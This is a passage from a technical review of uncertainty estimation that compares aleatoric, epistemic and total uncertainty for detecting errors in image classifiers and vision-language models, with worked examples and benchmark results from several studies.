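For example, a nature reserve may use a VLM to decide whether to send a warden to protect a rare bird. The reserve assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary trip and 9 to a missed rare bird. If the probability of a rare bird is $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ for sending the warden and $9p$ for not sending the warden. At a probability of 50%, the reserve should send the warden, with an expected loss of 0.5. At 10%, both choices have an expected loss of 0.9, so this is the hardest case for the reserve, although the entropy is less than half as large as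 at 50% (0.325 against 0.693).

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the measure. Suppose one ensemble member gives the rare bird a probability of 2% and another gives it 18%. Knowing which member is right would settle whether to send the warden and would lower the expected loss from 0.9 to 0.5. Measured by expected loss, 44% of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic, compared with 12% when measured by entropy.

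Even this 44% relies on one of the two members being right. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore define reducible uncertainty by what further training would do to the model's prediction. Write $h$ for the expected cost of the best choice, $p_n$ for the prediction after $n$ examples and $p_{n+m}$ for the prediction after $m$ more. The expected reduction is

$$h(p_n) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p_{n+m})\big]$$

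where the average is over the examples that might arrive. This requires only a way of updating the model, not an ensemble. It also makes the answer depend on which examples one plans to collect, as in Young's account of reducibility.

The true reduction is unknown until the examples arrive, so in practice one has to simulate them with a model, and the simulation can be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data, since nobody has an infinite amount. The method also requires knowing how bad each kind of mistake is. The reserve can specify this, but the developer of a general-purpose VLM doesn't know what decisions users will base on its answers.

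## Which part predicts errors in ordinary image classifiers

Splitting a prediction's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts can improve error detection only if the average prediction is miscalibrated, which follows from a short probability argument. Experiments on image classifiers, all with network designs from before 2025, show what each part detects in practice.

### A calibrated average makes the split redundant

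Suppose that whenever the members give a particular set of predictions, each label occurs as often as their average implies. A system that answers with the top label of the average is then right with probability

$$P(\text{correct} \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = \max_c \bar p_c$$

The right-hand side depends only on the average. AU and EU also depend on how the members differ, but under this assumption those differences don't help predict whether the answer is right once the average is known. In the worked example, the average was 50/50 both in case A, where every member was undecided, and in case B, where confident members contradicted each other, so the answer would be right half the time in either case.

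The best score for finding errors is therefore one minus the top average probability. If another score ranked a photograph with a 10% chance of error above one with a 40% chance, swapping the two would improve the ranking. TU gives the same ranking as the best score when there are only two labels, but it can give a worse one when there are more. For example, an average of 0.6 for one label and 0.1 for each of four others has an entropy of 1.23, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two labels, although the first answer is more likely to be right.

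AU or EU alone does worse still. A set of 300 photographs might contain 100 like case A, 100 like case B and 100 for which all four members give one bird a probability of 99%. If the averaged probabilities are correct, 50, 50 and 1 of the answers in these groups are wrong. TU then detects the errors with an AUROC of 0.744, but AU and EU each reach only 0.622, because AU scores case B as low as the third group and EU scores case A as low as the third group.

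The assumption is stronger than ordinary calibration. If 40 of the 100 case A answers and 60 of the 100 case B answers were right, half of the 50/50 predictions would be right and their ECE would be zero. The split would still help, because AU would detect errors among these 200 photographs with an AUROC of 0.6. If the two numbers were swapped, EU would detect the errors instead.

AU and EU don't show which of these situations applies. That depends on the gap between the average and the truth, the extra term in Alamri and colleagues' analysis, which you can measure only on examples with known answers.

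### When the average is miscalibrated

A bird classifier may receive a photograph of a species that is not among its labels. Any label it predicts is then wrong, however high the probability. If the ensemble members disagree more about such photographs than about photographs of listed species with the same average prediction, epistemic uncertainty will detect some errors that the average prediction misses.

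An ensemble with too few members can also give a distorted average. Suppose that half of all the networks one could train are certain that a bird is a robin, the other half are certain that it is a sparrow, and half of such birds are robins. The average over all the networks would be correct, at 50% for each bird. But half of all random samples of four networks will split three to one, which gives the top bird an average of 75% although that answer is right only 50% of the time. If four well-calibrated networks instead each give "robin" 75% for a blurred image, that answer is right 75% of the time. TU is 0.562 in both cases, but it is all epistemic in the first and all aleatoric in the second, so dividing TU into these two parts shows which answer is less reliable.

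It fails in one sample out of eight, when all four networks favour the same bird. The average is then 100% and EU is zero, but the answer is right only half the time. Adding more networks would solve this problem, but it would not help with a mistake that all the networks share, as in case D of the worked example.

### AU and EU usually rise and fall together

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts can add little if both parts rank images in nearly the same order. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this while comparing 19 uncertainty methods on 13 tasks. The tests used ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet and a different network on CIFAR-10.

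Twelve of the methods produce several predictions per image, which allows the standard split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for 11 of the 12 methods.

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) should correlate somewhat, because ambiguous kinds of picture are also scarcer in ImageNet and therefore harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much by correlating the models' EU, calculated from a related formula, with the disagreement between human labellers. That correlation was at most 0.45, far below 0.78. Distorting the images should have added EU, but it barely reduced the correlation between AU and EU.

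Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) found the same problem in medical images. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, they applied 13 methods to X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, using a small ResNet and a small vision transformer. AU and EU were significantly correlated for almost every method.

A high correlation does not show what either part responds to. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, tested this directly on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. They used three sets of images:

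- Artificial 3D shapes with blurred edges, which three simulated annotators outlined differently. The unfamiliar images had shapes with new colours, forms or positions.
- CT scans of lung nodules, each outlined by four people. The unfamiliar scans showed nodules of a different texture, or malignant nodules when training had included only benign ones.
- Street scenes from a video game, in which Kahl and colleagues randomly relabelled some classes one time in three. The unfamiliar images were photographs of real streets.

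For each set, they checked whether AU and EU were each high where the labels were ambiguous, and whether each separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. If the split worked perfectly, AU would pick out only the ambiguous labels and EU only the unfamiliar images, so the answers in each column would be yes, no, yes and no.

| Question | Artificial shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
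| Does AU follow ambiguity? | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Does EU follow ambiguity? | No | Often | No |
| Does EU detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does AU detect unfamiliar images? | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty worked best on the artificial shapes. On the lung scans, where people disagreed mainly about the edges of nodules, epistemic uncertainty was often high in the same places as aleatoric uncertainty.

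The street-scene results support the standard formula less than they appear to. One of the tested methods, the stochastic segmentation network, learns to produce several plausible segmentations of the same image. For this method, Kahl and colleagues reverse the standard names, calling the disagreement between the segmentations aleatoric and their average entropy epistemic. They attribute the best AU results on the street scenes to this method. The other methods put too much uncertainty at the edges of objects and too little on the relabelled areas.

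### Detecting wrong answers

On ImageNet, producing several predictions barely helped to detect errors. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of a single standard network's. Two "evidential" methods, which train one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, did considerably better. However, they classified images less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from every method.

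The same trade-off appeared in selective prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues rejected increasing shares of the most uncertain images and averaged the accuracy on the rest. All but one method scored above 0.91, but only a few beat the ordinary network. The evidential methods scored below it, because a system can detect its errors well and still make more of them.

Those comparisons use whichever of up to 14 scores worked best for each method, so they do not test AU against EU. An appendix compares the scores for two of the methods. For an ensemble of five separately trained networks, EU was among the worst scores for detecting errors. For a method that adds learned noise to a network's internal features, EU did as well as the scores based on total uncertainty. The ensemble result is what we would expect from the calibration argument, because the averaged prediction should be fairly reliable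 on familiar photographs.

Distorting the images should make the average less reliable, but the effect on error detection depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant even when distortions reduced accuracy to below 25%. On CIFAR-10, it fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet's training images are much more varied. They also found that the methods ranked very differently on the two datasets in 9 of the 13 tasks, so we can infer little about larger datasets from CIFAR-10 results alone.

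On the chest X-rays, most methods detected errors with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75. The best methods included ensembles and a network trained to predict whether an answer was correct. Baur and colleagues report only the best result from total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each method, so these figures don't show which of the three to use.

Segmentation gives a more direct comparison. Kahl and colleagues tested how well each score could be converted into a calibrated probability that a pixel's predicted label is correct, and total uncertainty (TU) worked best on every dataset. This fits the argument, since a pixel can be mislabeled either because the image is ambiguous or because the model hasn't learned enough.

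The results changed when Kahl and colleagues tried to identify whole images with poor segmentations. Total uncertainty performed above average on familiar images, but epistemic uncertainty did best on the lung scans and aleatoric uncertainty did best on the street scenes. The calibration argument does not rule this out, because it concerns the chance that one label is right, while this task involves judging thousands of labels together. The researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty did well on the street scenes because the random relabelling had become a major cause of failure.

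How the pixels' uncertainties are combined also matters. In scans with a single nodule, their sum mostly reflected the nodule's size. In one test on the lung scans, switching between two other ways of combining them affected the detection of unfamiliar images more than the usual variation between methods.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

To test uncertainty estimates on images unlike the training data, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with moderately distorted ones, on which accuracy was 27% lower. For almost every method, aleatoric uncertainty separated the two groups better than epistemic uncertainty did, even though epistemic uncertainty should have its clearest advantage on such images.

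This may not be a failure of the formula, because the distortions include blur and noise, which remove information from a picture and should therefore raise AU. The dropout results are consistent with this explanation. EU ranked first among all the scores for the mildest distortions but fell to seventh by the fourth of five severity levels, behind both TU and AU.

Baur and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because they altered the X-rays with noise, blur and masks. For many methods, AU predicted errors as well as EU or better. EU was the better predictor, with both the ResNet and the transformer, for ensembles of separate networks and for a version that needs less computation because the members share most of their layers. EU also had a higher AUROC than AU for two other methods with the ResNet and for one with the transformer.

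Christensen and colleagues avoided the problem of lost information by leaving three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST out of training. The unfamiliar pictures were then as clear as the familiar ones, yet AU still often detected them better than EU. Using more members improved the results for both but did not consistently put EU ahead. One likely reason is that a single network that has never seen a truck may split its probability between "car" and "airplane". If every member does this, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric even though the picture is clear.

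In the segmentation tests, by contrast, EU detected unfamiliar images better than AU or TU on all the datasets. The amount of ambiguity in the familiar images may explain the difference. If the familiar images are all clear, almost any uncertainty suggests that an image is unfamiliar, so AU works well. If many are blurred, AU is also high for those, while EU is not. Kahl and colleagues found that EU's advantage grew with the amount of ambiguity in the familiar images.

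The same tests help show whether the disagreement between predictions in test-time augmentation is aleatoric or epistemic. Kahl and colleagues found that it behaved much like the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble and often detected unfamiliar images better than dropout did. They recommend test-time augmentation as a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute, although ensembles were the most reliable across all the tasks.

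### Predicting where people disagree

When several people label the same photograph and disagree, the photograph is probably ambiguous, so Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy of the human labels as a reference for aleatoric uncertainty. On ImageNet, the best score from almost every method had a rank correlation with this entropy between 0.37 and 0.46. The correlation cannot reach 1 because many images have identical human entropy, but the highest possible value is unknown.

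Epistemic uncertainty also predicted human disagreement well, so a high value on a familiar image can't be taken as evidence that the model lacks training. The image may simply be ambiguous.

On the chest X-rays, the methods were tested on how well they identified conditions that the dataset marked as "uncertain" instead of present or absent. Almost all had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62, only slightly better than guessing. One possible reason is that a radiologist's doubt can depend on things not in the image, such as the patient's history.

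When Kahl and colleagues averaged segmentation results over methods, aleatoric uncertainty was the best predictor of ambiguous labels on every dataset. Its lead was clear on the street scenes, but separating it from epistemic uncertainty had no evident benefit on the lung scans.

### Results by task

The table compares AU, EU and TU on each task, where the experiments allow it.

| Task | Result | Tested by |
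|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, ImageNet | EU among the worst scores for an ensemble, level with total uncertainty for another method | Mucsányi and colleagues |
| Wrong pixels | TU best | Kahl and colleagues |
| Poor segmentations of familiar images | EU best on lung scans, AU best on street scenes | Kahl and colleagues |
| Distorted photographs | AU almost always better than EU | Mucsányi and colleagues |
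| Distorted X-rays | EU better for ensembles, AU equal or better for many other methods | Baur and colleagues |
| Classes left out of training | AU often better than EU | Christensen and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar scans and street scenes | EU better than AU | Kahl and colleagues |
| Human disagreement, ImageNet | Both AU and EU related to it | Mucsányi and colleagues |
| Ambiguous pixels | AU best on average, but hardly better than EU on lung scans | Kahl and colleagues |

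### Using a different estimator for each part

Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty in different ways can separate them better. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest class, was the best detector of distorted photographs. Its score was unrelated to human disagreement, as a purely epistemic score should be. The score's rank correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15, so the two together came closer to separating AU and EU than any single method did.

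However, the Mahalanobis method had an unfair advantage because it was the only one trained on distorted images of the same severity. The advantage disappeared at the next level of distortion. It was also the worst method at detecting errors on ordinary photographs. A familiar photograph can be close to its class and still be ambiguous, so a method that detects unfamiliar images well does not necessarily detect errors well.

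Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2025), in *Finer Disentanglement of Aleatoric Uncertainty Can Accelerate Chemical Histopathology Imaging*, used separate measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide which parts of a tissue sample to scan again. Their low-quality infrared scan takes 1/250 of the effort of a full one but leaves some tissue types hard to distinguish. They measured epistemic uncertainty as distance from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the prediction. They ignored the entropy wherever the distance was large, because entropy is unreliable far from the training data.

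Segmentation accuracy, measured by F1 score, was 53% with the quick scan and 60.5% with a full scan. Rescanning the fifth or so of pixels with the highest entropy raised the score to 55.8%, compared with 54.5% for rescanning the same number chosen at random. High entropy therefore helped find pixels for which better data would correct the answer, which is what aleatoric uncertainty is meant to indicate. A more elaborate version, which also predicts whether a better scan would resolve the uncertainty, scored lower, at 54.9%, but was better calibrated.

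Oh and colleagues then replaced both measures in that version with the AU and EU of a four-network ensemble. They rejected the predictions with the highest epistemic uncertainty in steps and measured the calibration of the rest. Their summary calibration score, where lower is better, worsened from 2.5 to 6.6. In this test, distance from the training data was better than disagreement between networks at finding predictions with unreliable probabilities. Those are also the predictions for which a separate epistemic score might improve error detection. However, the comparison covers only one dataset, and the ensemble result comes from a single run.

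## Which part predicts errors in vision-language models

A question about an image can have several right answers, whereas image classification usually has one right label. If a VLM is asked to name something in a photograph of a bird on a fence, it might output "a bird" half the time and "a fence" the other half. The entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as when it splits its answers evenly between "robin" and "sparrow" for a blurred photograph of one of them. But all its answers about the fence photograph are right, while half of its answers about the blurred one are wrong. This is a further reason to separate a VLM's uncertainty by source before using it to predict errors.

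### Sorting entropy with an answer key

Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, tested models on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, VL-Checklist and CREPE, whose descriptions people have checked. They gave each model two true and two false descriptions of each image, in random order, and asked it to pick a true one. GPT-4o was right on 89.1% of the VL-Checklist questions and 73.3% of the CREPE questions. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL scored 92.1% and 78.7%.

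Their split of the entropy depends on which descriptions are true. Epistemic entropy counts the true descriptions as a single outcome, whose probability $P_c$ is the sum of theirs:

$$H_{\text{epi}} = -P_c \ln P_c - \sum_{i\ \text{false}} p_i \ln p_i$$

Aleatoric entropy is the entropy between the true descriptions, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one:

$$H_{\text{ale}} = -\sum_{i\ \text{true}} \frac{p_i}{P_c} \ln \frac{p_i}{P_c}$$

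For a true description, $\ln p_i$ equals $\ln P_c + \ln (p_i/P_c)$. Substituting this into the ordinary entropy gives

$$H = H_{\text{epi}} + P_c\, H_{\text{ale}}$$

The factor $P_c$ is there because the choice between the two true descriptions arises only when the model picks one of them.

Suppose the model gives each of the two true descriptions a probability of 0.4 and each of the two false ones 0.1, so that $P_c$ is 0.8. The epistemic entropy is $0.8 \times 0.223 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.639$, and the aleatoric entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Weighting the aleatoric entropy by $P_c$ gives a total of $0.639 + 0.8 \times 0.693 = 1.194$, which matches the entropy of the four probabilities. This calculation uses a single distribution, whereas the standard formula, applied to only one member, would count all 1.194 nats as AU.

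Calculating either part requires knowing which descriptions are true. If the two descriptions with a probability of 0.4 each were the false ones, the model's output and total entropy would be the same, but the epistemic entropy would rise from 0.639 to 1.055. The definition therefore ties epistemic entropy to correctness, so anyone able to calculate it has no need for an uncertainty score.

Even with the key, epistemic entropy is low for confident mistakes. If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to one false description and 0.01 to each of the other three, its epistemic entropy is only 0.154. If the 0.97 were on a true description instead, the epistemic entropy would be 0.112.

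Liu and colleagues use the two parts for analysis, not to score a deployed model's predictions. Their analysis shows that much of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and so harmless. With the default prompt, epistemic entropy was only 1.01 to 1.27 times as large as aleatoric entropy, depending on the model and dataset.

### Total entropy against hint copying

Liu and colleagues compared several scores for detecting GPT-4o's errors without the answer key. All but one used entropy. The exception was the mutual information between the model's answer and a hint in the prompt, which measures how readily the model copies the hint. Of these scores, it is the closest to epistemic uncertainty.

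They also changed the prompt in three ways: rewording the instructions, reordering the descriptions, and reassigning the numbers that label them. For each kind of change, they averaged the four probabilities over ten versions of the prompt and took the entropy of the average. If each version counts as a member, this entropy is TU. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Score | Calls to the model | VL-Checklist | CREPE |
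|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-based mutual information | 20 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| Entropy, one prompt | 1 | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| Entropy, same prompt repeated | 10 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Entropy, reworded prompts | 10 | 0.778 | 0.644 |
| Entropy, reordered descriptions | 10 | 0.784 | 0.630 |
| Entropy, reassigned numbers | 10 | 0.767 | 0.641 |
| Sum of the three prompt-change entropies | 30 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| Sum of three image-change entropies | 30 | 0.770 | 0.629 |

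Repeating one prompt ten times made little difference, so most of the gain comes from changing the input rather than from the extra calls. The altered prompts were on average less accurate on VL-Checklist than the default one, so better prompts don't explain the gain. Stretching, rotating and adding noise to the images helped less than changing the text. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models are already trained on altered images.

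Mutual information did poorly because many questions had exactly the same value, especially those with low uncertainty. Ties count as half in AUROC. If 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones share the lowest value, the AUROC can't exceed 0.76, even if the score ranks all the other answers perfectly. Ties also cause problems for selective prediction, because a system that should answer only the safest 30% of questions can't pick them out if half of all questions share the lowest score. Counting the distinct answers over ten repeats has the same weakness, and gave AUROCs of 0.676 and 0.582.

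This result counts against one coarse estimate of EU, and a finer one might do better. Liu and colleagues did not report AU and EU separately for their ten versions of each prompt, so their figures don't show how much of the gain came from disagreement between versions.

### What a single prompt hides

An invented example shows what such disagreement could add. A model that can't judge any of four descriptions might give 85% to whichever comes first and 5% to each of the others. With one prompt, its entropy is 0.588, so it looks fairly confident. If each description comes first equally often, the average prediction is 25% for each, with an entropy of 1.386. Treating the different orders as members gives an AU of 0.588 and an EU of 0.799. A model that gives 85% to the same description wherever it appears also has an AU of 0.588, but its EU is zero.

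Liu and colleagues found signs of this effect in both models. They measured how much lower the epistemic entropy was with one prompt than with the average over ten altered prompts. They used linear regression to relate this drop to the model's confidence, defined as the averaged probability of the true descriptions.

When the order of the descriptions changed, GPT-4o's regression coefficient was −0.76 on VL-Checklist and −0.39 on CREPE. On VL-Checklist, if confidence is 0.4 lower for one question than for another, the epistemic entropy that a single prompt doesn't reveal is about 0.30 higher. Across six kinds of change and two datasets, each model had 12 coefficients, all negative. All 12 were significant for GPT-4o, but only eight were for Qwen2-VL. Aleatoric entropy showed no clear pattern, and 19 of its 24 coefficients were not significant.

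A single prompt therefore understates uncertainty most on questions where the model's predictions are least certain. A doubtful answer can then rank as less uncertain than a safe one, which would explain why averaging over prompts improves AUROC.

Part of the negative relation is arithmetic, though. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average entropy, so some loss from using one prompt is expected. The possible loss also depends on the confidence. Epistemic entropy can be as high as 1.04 at an averaged confidence of 0.5, but it can't exceed 0.06 at 0.99, where using a single prompt can therefore lose very little.

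### Does only epistemic uncertainty matter?

Liu and colleagues claim that only epistemic uncertainty indicates a model's confidence, because aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with perfect knowledge. This seems to conflict with the argument that neither kind of uncertainty adds anything once the average prediction is calibrated, but that argument assumes each question has one right answer, and the test questions Liu and colleagues use have two.

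Three cases show where the claim holds. In each, the model gives two answers a calibrated probability of 50%.

| Case | Right answers | Chance of error | Name used by Liu and colleagues | Name under the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A bird" or "a fence" | Both | 0% | Aleatoric | Aleatoric, if every member is undecided |
| Robin or sparrow, blurred photograph | One | 50% | Epistemic | Aleatoric, if every member is undecided |
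| Robin or sparrow, little training on either | One | 50% | Epistemic | Epistemic, if confident members disagree |

With their definitions, the claim is close to true by construction, because any probability on a wrong answer counts towards epistemic entropy, even for the blurred photograph, where no amount of training would help. The claim doesn't carry over to AU in the standard formula, because that AU accounts for all the risk of error with the blurred photograph but reflects no risk of error with the bird on the fence.

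The claim is more reasonable if "confidence" means low epistemic uncertainty. But a user who wants to know whether an answer is wrong has to consider information missing from the image as much as gaps in the model's training.

The calibrated-average argument also extends to questions with several right answers. If $m(y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ is acceptable, the best error score is $1 - m(y)$ for the answer the model gave. When only one answer can be right, the values of $m$ sum to one and the best score is one minus the top averaged probability, as before. When several can be right, the sum can exceed one. For example, "a bird" and "a fence" would each have an $m$ of 1, although the model gives each only half the time. Neither AU nor EU estimates $1 - m(y)$.

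### Disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of AU, EU and TU for generated answers in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They tested five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each on ten tasks, seven of them question answering and the other three school mathematics, translation and summarising. None of the tasks involves images, so the results are only indirect evidence about VLMs.

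Their measures use the similarity of answers instead of entropy. A similarity score runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that mean the same thing. For a given model:

- AU is one minus the average similarity among that model's own answers.
- TU is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of all the models in the panel.
- EU is TU minus AU.

Suppose the model always answers "robin", as do two of the other four models, while the remaining two always answer "sparrow". If the similarity between the two answers is 0, AU is 0, TU is 0.4 and EU is 0.4. When every similarity is either 0 or 1, averaging these measures over all five models gives the squared-loss version of the standard split. A single model's EU is negative when its answers resemble the panel's more than they resemble each other.

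Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and sorted the answers into thirds by AU. In the lowest third, wrong answers had higher EU than right ones, and this gap shrank as AU rose. The gap was also significant among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where a model gives almost exactly the same answer each time. So disagreement with other models can reveal some errors that a model makes consistently.

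This doesn't show that the split itself is useful. For answers with AU close to zero, EU and TU are almost equal, so they rank these answers in nearly the same order. Someone who uses TU for all answers already benefits from the disagreement.

The selective-prediction results also favour TU. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. This area is the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all shares of questions a model might answer.

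| Task | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several documents | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| CoQA, questions within a conversation | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| Natural Questions, questions from real users | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.323 |
| AmbigQA, partly ambiguous questions | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.278 |

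TU did best on all ten tasks. AU beat EU on seven of them and lost to it on the first three in the table. The number of sampled answers does not explain TU's advantage over AU, because both used ten. TU used two from each of the five models, and AU used ten from one model.

TU beat AU even when the tested model was larger and more accurate than the rest of the panel. In one test, adding a single model less than half the size of the tested one helped. Extra knowledge from the other models might explain TU's advantage in other cases, since a weak model will often differ from a strong one when it is wrong, but it is less likely to explain these results.

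Hamidieh and colleagues also found that EU detected errors best on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. Across the tasks, EU's AUROC had a correlation of 0.72 with the overlap between the models' right answers. Disagreement is a good sign of error when models agree on right answers and give different wrong ones. It works poorly for summaries, because two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal. It also fails when the models can answer different questions correctly, because a model that is the only one to get an answer right disagrees with all the others.

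These conditions should matter for images too. Disagreement between VLMs should be a much better sign of errors when a question has one short answer, such as "How many birds are on the fence?", than when a prompt has many good answers, such as "Describe this picture." Vashurin and colleagues tested four VLMs on short questions about images. Total uncertainty predicted errors slightly better than the aleatoric part, and epistemic uncertainty did worst, which matches the more common result in the text-only tasks.

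### Where people disagree

If aleatoric uncertainty reflects ambiguity in the image or question, it should be high when people give different answers. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares the predictions of two VLMs, BEiT3 and the older LXMERT, with human answers from VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. Ten people answered each question and marked whether they were confident in their answer (yes, maybe or no). Both models choose from a fixed list of answers, so they give a probability for each one.

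Lan and colleagues converted the marks to numbers and divided the questions into thirds by the average confidence of the people who answered them. The results for BEiT3 were:

| People's uncertainty | Different human answers per question | Accuracy | Distance from human answers | Gap in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 92.1% | 0.455 | 0.575 |
| Medium | 3.97 | 84.5% | 0.437 | 0.546 |
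| High | 4.82 | 75.9% | 0.416 | 0.503 |

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. BEiT3 made more errors on questions that people found uncertain, and so did LXMERT, whose accuracy fell from 76.1% to 57.6%. The scoring rule contributes to this because an answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, which is less likely when their answers vary more.

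BEiT3's predictions were far from the human answers in all three thirds, and furthest where people were most certain. In one example, people split fairly evenly among green, yellow and blue, but BEiT3 put almost all its probability on green. The gap in entropy is an absolute difference, so it shows that the amounts differ widely, but not whether the model's entropy rises and falls with human disagreement.

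Lan and colleagues then adjusted BEiT3's softmax temperature to improve its calibration. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.039, but the distance from the human answers rose from 0.436 to 0.488 and the entropy gap from 0.541 to 0.670. When they instead chose the temperature to match the human answers, the distance fell to 0.340 and the entropy gap to 0.333.

The scoring rule may explain why calibrating a model for accuracy conflicts with matching the distribution of human answers. Suppose four people answer "blue and gray", three "blue" and three "gray". All three answers get full marks, so a model calibrated for accuracy should be certain that "blue and gray" will be marked correct, but a model that matches the human answers should give it a probability of only 40%. Variation among acceptable answers adds no risk of error, so a model can be well calibrated for correctness while its entropy is a poor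 measure of ambiguity.

Uncertainty in newer VLMs also follows human disagreement only loosely. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge all 225 items twice, first from a caption and later from the photograph it described. For each item, they judged whether a statement was true, false or undecided. Thirteen VLMs with 2 to 27 billion parameters did the same task.

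People disagreed with each other about as much when shown the photograph as when shown the caption. The average entropy of their labels was 0.54 with the photograph and 0.47 with the caption, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models were less accurate and generally more uncertain with the photographs. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy, for example, fell from 82.8% with captions to 55.3% with photographs. Riedler and colleagues found that the models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with people's uncertainty.

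Since human disagreement barely changed, much of the added entropy probably reflects the models' weaker ability to interpret images. But each entropy value came from a single model with fixed weights, so the standard formula would count all of that entropy as aleatoric.

Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of doubt. When the five people split three to two over a photograph, their average confidence was still 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.41 when they all agreed. Many were confident in different interpretations of the same photograph.

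Disagreement between models is not a much better guide to human disagreement than a single model's uncertainty score, at least for ordinary image classifiers. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared human votes on small photographs and on faces with the predictions of eight classifiers. Scores from single classifiers had rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 with the entropy of the votes. The divergence between the eight, computed with the same formula as EU, correlated only modestly better. On half of the small photographs, all eight classifiers chose the same label although people had not. That figure overstates the problem, because about 50 people labelled each photograph and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement.

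### Scores that skip the split

Most practical scores for VLMs do not separate AU from EU. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared such scores on 12 generative VLMs from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on questions from five benchmarks and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were right.

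The scores came from three sources:

- Token probabilities. One score is the highest entropy at any token of the answer.
- Differences in meaning between ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy uses clusters, while kernel language entropy uses degrees of entailment. VL-Uncertainty also blurs the image and rewords the question before each answer.
- The model's judgement of its own answer. It can state a percentage, or it can see its answer again and choose between "true" and "false". The probability of "true" is called P(true).

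The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 12 models. A pass is one run of the VLM, and the run that produces the answer counts as a pass.

| Score | Passes | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
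| VL-Uncertainty | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Stated percentage | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Under the standard formula, token entropy, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy would count as aleatoric. They reach an AUROC of up to 0.76 without measuring disagreement between models.

VL-Uncertainty adds a source of variation that could produce epistemic uncertainty, but on average it did no better than semantic entropy from plain sampling. Liu and colleagues, however, did get gains from changing prompts. This may be because their changes included the order and numbering of the options, to which multiple-choice answers are especially sensitive, and because they used token probabilities instead of a few sampled answers.

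For short answers, temperature matters as much as the choice of score. VLM users often generate answers at a low temperature, such as 0.1, which leaves most entropies close to zero. Computing the score from a second run at a temperature of 1 raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75. The user still gets the answer from the first run.

Which score best predicts errors also depends on the length of the answer. The most direct comparison is on the MM-Vet benchmark, where Seifi and colleagues asked the same 218 questions twice, first requesting brief answers and then detailed ones. Accuracy barely changed, from 55.4% to 54.6%, but the AUROC of token entropy at temperature 1 fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of P(true) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. In a long answer, the most uncertain token may reflect a choice of wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

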